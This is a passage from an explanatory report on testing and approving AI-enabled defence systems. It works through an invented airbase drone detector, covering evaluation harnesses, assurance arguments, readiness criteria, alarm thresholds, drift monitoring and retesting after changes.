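Testers should measure the search and the model separately. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model answers correctly 95% of the time with the passage and 40% without it. Overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 89.5%. A model that scored 97% with the passage would raise this to 91.3%, but a search that found the right passage for 98% of questions would raise it to 93.9%.

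The model may not use the collection, even if it is sound. To test this, the team can change one fact in a copy of a procedure, for example by raising a height limit from 120 to 130 metres, and see whether the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model is answering from its training data, which nobody at the base can check.

### Mystic Depot

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a shared way to do much of this work. The project, Mystic Depot, has two parts. One is an evaluation harness, software that gives any supplier's model the same tests and scores the answers the same way. The other is a method for writing government benchmarks. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*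 (2026) reports that the harness must run on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection, simulate poor communications, and automatically attack the models with hostile prompts. The benchmarks must resist gaming and use openly available models to set a baseline, according to ExecutiveGov.

Peck reports in Military Times that the notice also calls for a comparison of people, models and the two together. This matters because people can perform worse with a good model than without it. If guards alone answer 85% of questions correctly, the assistant alone 80%, and guards with the assistant 82%, the guards are accepting some wrong answers they would not have given themselves. War on the Rocks cites a 2024 evaluation in which Maven correctly identified 60% of objects and human analysts 84%, but gives no figure for analysts working with Maven. Press accounts of the notice do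 not mention calibration, so a harness could meet the requirements they describe without measuring whether a model's stated confidence is accurate.

Companies had until 24 March, 13 days after the notice appeared, to respond. The Defense Innovation Unit often awards contracts within 60 to 90 days, which would have meant late May to late June. The unit does not seem to have announced an award, although it may have made one. Until a shared harness exists, each programme that adopts a new model has to supply its own questions and markers.

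## Deciding whether the system is fit for use

In the invented example, the drone detector's testers can inspect everything they need, unlike testers of a closed language model, but their results are mixed. The training data lack 16 of the 128 pairs of conditions. The confidence scores are off by an average of 4.4 percentage points, within the base's limit of 5. The detector caught 185 of 200 test approaches, or 92.5%, but the lower end of the 95% interval is 88%, below the required 90%. An official must decide whether guards may use the detector, and in which conditions.

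### Who decides, and at which reviews

In the United States, that official is the milestone decision authority, who approves a programme's move from one stage to the next. Testers supply evidence and advice. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing lists what reviewers are likely to ask about AI at each stage. For the drone detector, the main questions would be:

| Review | Questions |
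|---|---|
| Early programme decisions | Are there enough images of drones and birds to train and test a detector? |
| Operational test readiness review | Did the detector do anything unexplained in developmental testing? Could guards notice and stop it if it happened again? |
| Last decision before full production | Does the detector meet every requirement? Who will keep its data up to date as drones change? |
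| Pre-fielding review | Who will monitor the detector, and which changes will require more testing? |

A safety evaluator, typically the test manager, must issue a safety release before service members take part in an operational test. Fielding requires a separate safety confirmation.

The pre-fielding review checks compliance with Directive 3000.09 and involves two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The guidebook treats the review as mandatory for every AI-enabled system. But the directive covers autonomy in weapon systems, and the drone detector only warns guards, so the programme should ask early whether the review applies.

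The largest programmes, and any others on the oversight list of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, also need the director's report before they go beyond limited deployment, according to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. DAU explains that the director gives an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. A camera system for one airbase would probably not be on the list, but its decision-maker should ask both questions. The score from an inadequate test, good or poor, is not a sound reason to field the system or to reject it.

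The answers lead to one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | When the evidence supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Field | The system meets its requirements across the operating conditions | The interval for the detection rate starts above 90%, and the data have no important gaps |
| Field with operating limits | It meets them in conditions that users can recognise | The detector passes by day but not at dusk |
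| Return for more data or training | The developer can probably correct the weakness, or the test was too small | The training data contain few images of dusk |
| Reject | More data would not help, or users would do better without the system | Drones at the required range cover six pixels and look the same as crows |

Epistemic uncertainty, such as uncertainty caused by a shortage of dusk images, is a reason to return a system for more data. Aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to reject the system, unless the base can use a better camera or shorten the required range.

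### Building an assurance argument

An assurance argument sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for the claim, and the reasoning that connects them. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose one for the Pentagon, where most of them work in the Chief Digital and AI Office. The argument's main claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service. The programme breaks this claim into smaller ones and decides in advance what evidence each one needs and who can accept it.

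They want a single argument because separate reviews can miss faults that involve more than one review's area. In one of their examples, security testers look for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both approve the robot, although an attacker could make it move dangerously by altering the images its model receives.

An argument that contains only favourable evidence is suspect. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory advises testers to try to make a system misbehave. According to Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), testers who find no negative evidence at all probably haven't looked hard enough. For the drone detector, the argument might look like this:

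| Claim | Evidence for it | Doubt that would defeat it | State of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data cover the operating conditions | 112 of 128 pairs are present | Drones will approach in the missing conditions | Defeated for snow and for most flights by fixed-wing drones |
| The detector catches at least 90% of drones | 185 of 200 approaches | The true rate could be 88% | Unresolved |
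| The confidence scores are accurate | An average error of 4.4 points | Errors in different conditions cancel out | Defeated at dusk, where only 60% of a sample of outputs scored 0.9 were correct |
| Guards act on alarms in time | None yet | Guards ignore alarms or react too late | Unsupported |

Some doubts are about the evidence for a claim rather than the claim itself. If the same pilot flew all 200 approaches along the same route, the detector might still catch 90% of real drones, but the flights would be weak evidence that it does. Testers should record these doubts too, because resolving them requires a better test rather than a better detector.

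The last claim needs its own evidence because technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, as CNAS notes. For example, if the detector raises an alarm for 92.5% of approaches and the guards react in time to 95% of those alarms, they stop or report only 88% of approaches.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Dstl recommends more assurance for systems that many people will use for years, or whose failures would be likely or severe. A three-month trial of one camera therefore needs less evidence than buying cameras for every airbase.

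Operating limits restrict the claim to the system's "defined scope". If the evidence does not support the claim for all conditions, the programme can narrow the scope until it does. But a detector approved only for clear mornings would have little military value, even if the argument for approving it were sound. The decision-maker should therefore ask what share of real approaches falls within the scope.

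Kapusta and colleagues describe a process but do not report applying it to a system. They leave each programme to choose its test methods and set acceptable levels of performance and risk, so two programmes could follow the process correctly and accept very different detectors.

### Readiness levels and maturity scores

The Pentagon has long used technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in operations). *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that these levels suit hardware better than AI. The paper points out that a model can reach level 7, which requires a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The levels also do not cover data quality or users' trust in the system.

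They propose five criteria, each with its own minimum:

- **Alignment:** the system's behaviour matches commanders' goals and legal limits.
- **Justified confidence:** test results support trust in its performance.
- **Governance:** someone is responsible for monitoring it, controlling versions and shutting it down.
- **Data readiness:** the training and test data suit the mission.
- **Human readiness:** users have the training and procedures to work with it.

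The drone detector would fall short on justified confidence because the lower end of its interval is below 90%. It would also fall short on data readiness for winter. Browne and Bailey would allow a system with a partial shortfall into service if the need were urgent and commanders knew about the weakness. They would also allow it under strict conditions on its use. However, they treat some failures, such as very low confidence, as reasons to stop.

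A maturity model grades how thoroughly an organisation has done its work. Darling and colleagues suggest grading each aspect of trustworthiness at each stage of development. In their illustrative scale for robustness, level 1 is informal testing and level 2 is documented tests in known operating conditions. Level 3 adds performance bounds and uses measurements, such as uncertainty, to choose new test scenarios. Level 4 adds statistical guarantees, and level 5 adds mathematical proof.

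Testers could place the drone detector at maturity level 2 or 3, because it has performance bounds but its uncertainty was not used to choose the test flights. Darling and colleagues have not scored their detector. They ask how to turn a finding such as high uncertainty over forest at dusk into a maturity level, but do not answer the question.

*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) offers a more practical tool, a set of checklists for planning tests. One checklist has 14 items on a programme's detailed requirements, including whether they specify a way to replace the model. If they do, an AI expert examines the procedure; otherwise, testers ask for a demonstration and record any risk to the mission. Pomales and Charnetzki, who work for the non-profit MITRE, were still looking for pilot projects to validate their recommendations.

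| Approach | What it would add for the drone detector | What its proponents demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance argument (Kapusta and colleagues) | A record of which claims hold and which doubts remain | A process, without an application to a real system |
| Readiness criteria (Browne and Bailey) | Separate minimums, so that good detection cannot excuse poor data | An argument that existing tools make the criteria practical |
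| Maturity levels (Darling and colleagues) | A grade for how well the team tested | A preliminary link between uncertainty and errors, but no maturity score |
| Checklists (Pomales and Charnetzki) | Early warning of missing requirements | A worked example of how answers lead to test recommendations |

None of this work shows that systems with better grades fail less often in service. Until someone shows this, the grades are useful for organising evidence but cannot replace a measured detection rate.

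### How one score can hide a weakness

Suppose an official averages three of the drone detector's results: 87.5% for data coverage, 95.6% for calibration (100 minus the average error) and 92.5% for detection. The average is about 92%, which appears to pass a 90% limit. The average would be the same if coverage fell to 80% and detection rose to 100%, but the base would know even less about how the detector performed in snow.

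Separate minimums prevent this, but they can also reject a sound system. If such a system had a 90% chance of passing each of five criteria, and the results were independent, it would pass all five only 59% of the time. When it failed, the programme would spend money correcting faults that did not exist. Minimums also do not help if each criterion is an average. Data coverage of 87.5% could meet a minimum of 85% even with most of the snow data missing. Browne and Bailey's example avoids this problem because they would rate a model trained on summer images low for winter operations specifically.

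Darling and colleagues propose a formal comparison of trade-offs. For example, a developer might offer three settings. Setting A detects 95% of drones with 40 false alarms a night, B detects 90% with 10, and C detects 88% with 15. C can be ruled out because B detects more drones with fewer false alarms. The comparison is not enough to choose between A and B, because that choice requires a judgement about how much a missed drone matters compared with a false alarm.

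A single score can still help a headquarters see which of its 50 programmes needs attention. Officials deciding whether to field one system should instead use a minimum for each important measure under each important condition.

### Operating limits for the drone detector

The testers had planned from the start to report results by light level. None of their 200 approaches took place in snow or used a fixed-wing drone. The invented results are:

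| Light | Detected | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 117 of 120 | 97.5% | 93% to 99% |
| Dusk | 33 of 40 | 82.5% | 68% to 91% |
| Night | 35 of 40 | 87.5% | 74% to 95% |
| All | 185 of 200 | 92.5% | 88% to 95% |

By day, the detector meets the 90% requirement for the drones used in the test. Testing at three light levels gives it three chances to pass by luck, but a stricter daytime interval that allows for this would still start at 91%. At dusk and at night, the requirement lies inside the intervals, so the detector has neither passed nor clearly failed.

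Limiting the detector to daytime without snow would remove 11 of the 16 missing pairs: all nine that involve snow, and the two that combine fixed-wing drones with dusk and night. The other five combine fixed-wing drones with trees, buildings, hillside and the two longer ranges. No operating limit can remove these, because the base can observe the light and the weather but cannot choose which drones an opponent sends. The base needs another way to detect fixed-wing drones, such as radar or a guard who keeps watching the sky.

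A limit does not have to mean switching the detector off. If guards alone notice half of all drones, as in the earlier example, a detector that catches between 68% and 91% at dusk is still a useful aid. The danger is that guards will watch less carefully because they have it. The evidence supports these limits:

| Condition | Limit | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Day, no snow | Guards may rely on alarms for drones with rotors, but someone must watch for fixed-wing drones | Training and test flights with fixed-wing drones |
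| Dusk | Alarms on, confidence score hidden, guards keep a full watch | More training flights at dusk, then a new test of detection and calibration |
| Night | Alarms on, guards keep a full watch | More test flights, and retraining if the rate stays below 90% |
| Snow | The computer records alarms but does not show them to guards | Training flights in snow, then a separate test |

One flight can supply several of the 16 pairs missing from the training data, so filling the gaps would take fewer flights than covering each pair separately. A fixed-wing drone that approaches in snow at dusk, in front of trees and from more than 1,000 metres, supplies seven of the missing pairs. Six well-chosen combinations would supply all 16, and flying each one ten times would take 60 flights.

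Testing would take longer, because even if the detector's true rate were 95%, the base would need about 190 test approaches for each limit it wanted to lift. It could start by testing at dusk, when an opponent who knew about the limits would be likely to attack.

### When to sound the alarm

The decision-maker also has to approve the drone probability at which the detector sounds an alarm. This should depend on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If *p* is the probability of a drone, the expected costs are:

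cost of an alarm = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

cost of silence = p × cost of a missed drone

An alarm is the cheaper choice when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed drone)

If a missed drone is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. With a ratio of 19 to 1 it would be 0.05, and with 4 to 1, 0.2. A base that sounded alarms only above 0.9 would be acting as if a false alarm were nine times as bad as a missed drone. The base should not copy its alarm threshold from the example contract, which uses 0.9 to define the alarms that count towards the detection requirement.

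The rule works only if the stated probability is accurate. Suppose the detector gives a sighting a drone probability of 0.10, or very slightly more, and sounds an alarm. The table shows the expected costs for different true probabilities, counting one false alarm as 1:

| True probability of a drone | Cost of an alarm | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
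| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 |

If the true probability is 0.04, the expected loss is 0.96 with the alarm and would have been 0.36 with silence, so the wrong probability adds 0.60 per sighting. In 1,000 such sightings, the alarms would catch 40 drones and disturb the guards for nothing 960 times. If the detector instead stays silent because it gives a probability of 0.08 when the true one is 0.20, the error adds 1.00 per sighting.

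Errors far from the threshold matter much less. A drone probability of 0.95 that should be 0.90 still raises the alarm. The average calibration error does not reflect this difference. If 5% of outputs are close to the threshold and their probabilities are wrong by 0.06, they add only 0.003 to the average. Testers should therefore separately check the calibration of outputs with a drone probability around 0.1. In a detector with two labels, those are the outputs labelled "bird" with a confidence of about 0.9.

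Setting the cost ratio is the commander's job. The ratio is also less stable than the formula suggests, because the hundredth false alarm of the night does more harm than the first if the guards have stopped listening.

### Whether guards decide better when they see the uncertainty

The base could show guards the drone probability with each alarm, in the hope that they would check the doubtful ones more carefully. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, tested whether such information helps. The team, led by a researcher at the US Army's research laboratory, asked 445 people recruited online to make yes-or-no judgements about strangers, such as whether a student would pass a course. The questions came from three public datasets on income, credit and school results.

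For each dataset, one group got no help, another saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Each of the nine groups had nearly 50 people. After eight practice questions, each person answered 40 more, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time, and then learned whether they had been right. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. On the selected questions, the model was right 88% of the time for income, 76% for credit and 82% for school results.

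People who saw the uncertainty made more accurate decisions than those who saw only the prediction, and their confidence better matched their accuracy. In a second experiment, several ways of displaying the uncertainty worked about equally well.

But the uncertainty estimates in this study were better than a fielded system could provide. The researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and measured how much the model's output varied. They used the true answers to choose and check the estimates, and said that using the technique without those answers would be "reckless and naive". The participants were also under no time pressure and got feedback after every answer, while a guard may never learn whether a distant smudge was a drone. The study is good evidence that accurate uncertainty estimates can help people, but it does not show that a detector's own scores will help guards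 at dusk.

Other evidence is mixed. Marusich and colleagues cite studies in which people made better decisions with accurate probabilities in weather forecasts than with yes-or-no forecasts. They also report that earlier experiments with AI had conflicting results, possibly because some researchers invented the model's confidence and others did not check whether it was accurate. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict incomes with a model's help. Showing the model's confidence led participants to rely on the model more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their predictions more accurate.

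One explanation is that people can correct a model only where they have knowledge it lacks. Suppose a detector is right on 95% of 700 clear pictures and 45% of 300 doubtful ones, or 800 in total. If guards can judge 70% of the doubtful pictures correctly, using a score to select which pictures they check could raise the total to 875. If they also get only 45% of the doubtful ones right, the total stays at 800 even with a perfectly accurate score.

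The base can test whether the scores help its own guards. Each guard would work through one set of recorded sightings with the scores visible and another of equal difficulty with the scores hidden, in random order. The testers should use the detector's real scores, including the inflated ones at dusk, and measure how long each guard takes and how often the guard is right. If the scores slow the guards down without making them more accurate, the display should show only the alarm.

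### What reopens the decision

Approval to use the detector should state the conditions for withdrawing it. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires the programme manager to set criteria for further testing after fielding. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan and name the performance measures that testers will recheck if the threat changes or the system gets new sensors or data feeds. AcqNotes' *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a reference page on defence purchasing, also lists system changes, new environments and new threats as reasons for follow-on tests.

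Kapusta and colleagues would also reassess a system at regular intervals and whenever someone identified an unexpected risk. Regular reviews matter because some changes happen too slowly to prompt an unscheduled one. If opponents replaced a tenth of their drones with a new type every month, no single week would look unusual.

The manual also calls for automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem. If the opponent's drones have changed, the earlier version will probably do no better, and the safer mode is a full watch by the guards.

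### Detecting drift without labels

Drift is a distribution shift that develops after fielding. The manual requires testers to make timely detection of drift possible but does not specify a method. Drift is hard to detect because nobody labels the sightings in daily use, so the base cannot simply compute the system's detection rate each week.

The base can monitor quantities that need no labels. The simplest are the brightness and sharpness of the images, the share of sightings that set off an alarm, and the average confidence score. It can also use the distances between datasets described earlier, with last month's images in place of the test images. Suppose that 1,000 sightings a week normally produce about 120 alarms. If sightings were independent, the number would rarely fall below 89 or rise above 151 by chance, so 170 alarms would justify an investigation. But birds arrive in flocks,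 so sightings are not independent, and the base should set the limits from the variation in past weeks.

An alert of this kind shows that something has changed, but the cause may be a dirty lens, the spring migration or an increase in drones. Checking more indicators also produces more false alerts. If the base checks ten indicators every week, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alert, it will get about five false alerts a year.

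The absence of an alert is weak evidence that a system is working. The Air Force's target-recognition program stayed confident when most of its answers were wrong, so monitoring its confidence would not have revealed the errors. Drones disguised as gulls could leave every indicator unchanged, and the base could not detect them without labels.

It therefore needs a few labelled cases from current conditions. Experts could check a random sample of sightings each week, including some that set off no alarm. The base could also test for missed drones directly by flying its own drone at the fence without notice. Five flights a week would give 20 in four weeks. If the detection rate were still 92.5%, a rule to investigate after five or more misses in a block of 20 would raise a false alert in about one block in 70. The same rule would catch a fall to 70% in about three blocks out of four. Smaller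 drops would take longer to find, and flights with an old drone would not reveal a weakness against a new one.

### What to retest after a change

Dstl advises testing again after every change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware. That need not mean repeating the whole trial. For the drone detector, the minimum would be:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | Detection on the fixed set of recordings and on some new flights; calibration, alarm threshold and the check for unfamiliar inputs; results for each light level |
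| New camera | Data coverage and image quality; detection and calibration on live flights, because old recordings do not show what the new camera sees |
| New or updated computer | The same recordings on both computers, comparing outputs and processing time |
| New theatre | The list of conditions, coverage, the ratio of birds to drones, live detection, calibration and the guards' workload |
| New type of drone | Flights with that type, or the closest available substitute |
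| New screen or guard procedure | The guards' accuracy and reaction time; the model itself has not changed |

Retraining a model changes its scores, so the other figures that depend on them need to be measured again along with the detection rate. Suppose an update raises detection from 92% to 94% but also makes the model less confident, moving its drone probabilities towards 0.5. The old calibration temperature no longer fits, so drones may be present in only 4% of the cases where the model gives a probability of 0.10, and the guards get hundreds of extra false alarms despite the higher detection rate.

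The manual requires test plans to state how often developers retrain their models and which tests follow. Testers must also automate tests as far as possible. For the airbase, a computer could run every new version on the stored recordings overnight, and the team could save its flights for versions that pass. The operating limits stay in force until the team has evidence for the new version. If the developer added 60 flights to fill the 16 missing pairs, data coverage would reach 100%, but guards would still have to keep a full watch in snow until the detector passed a test in snow.
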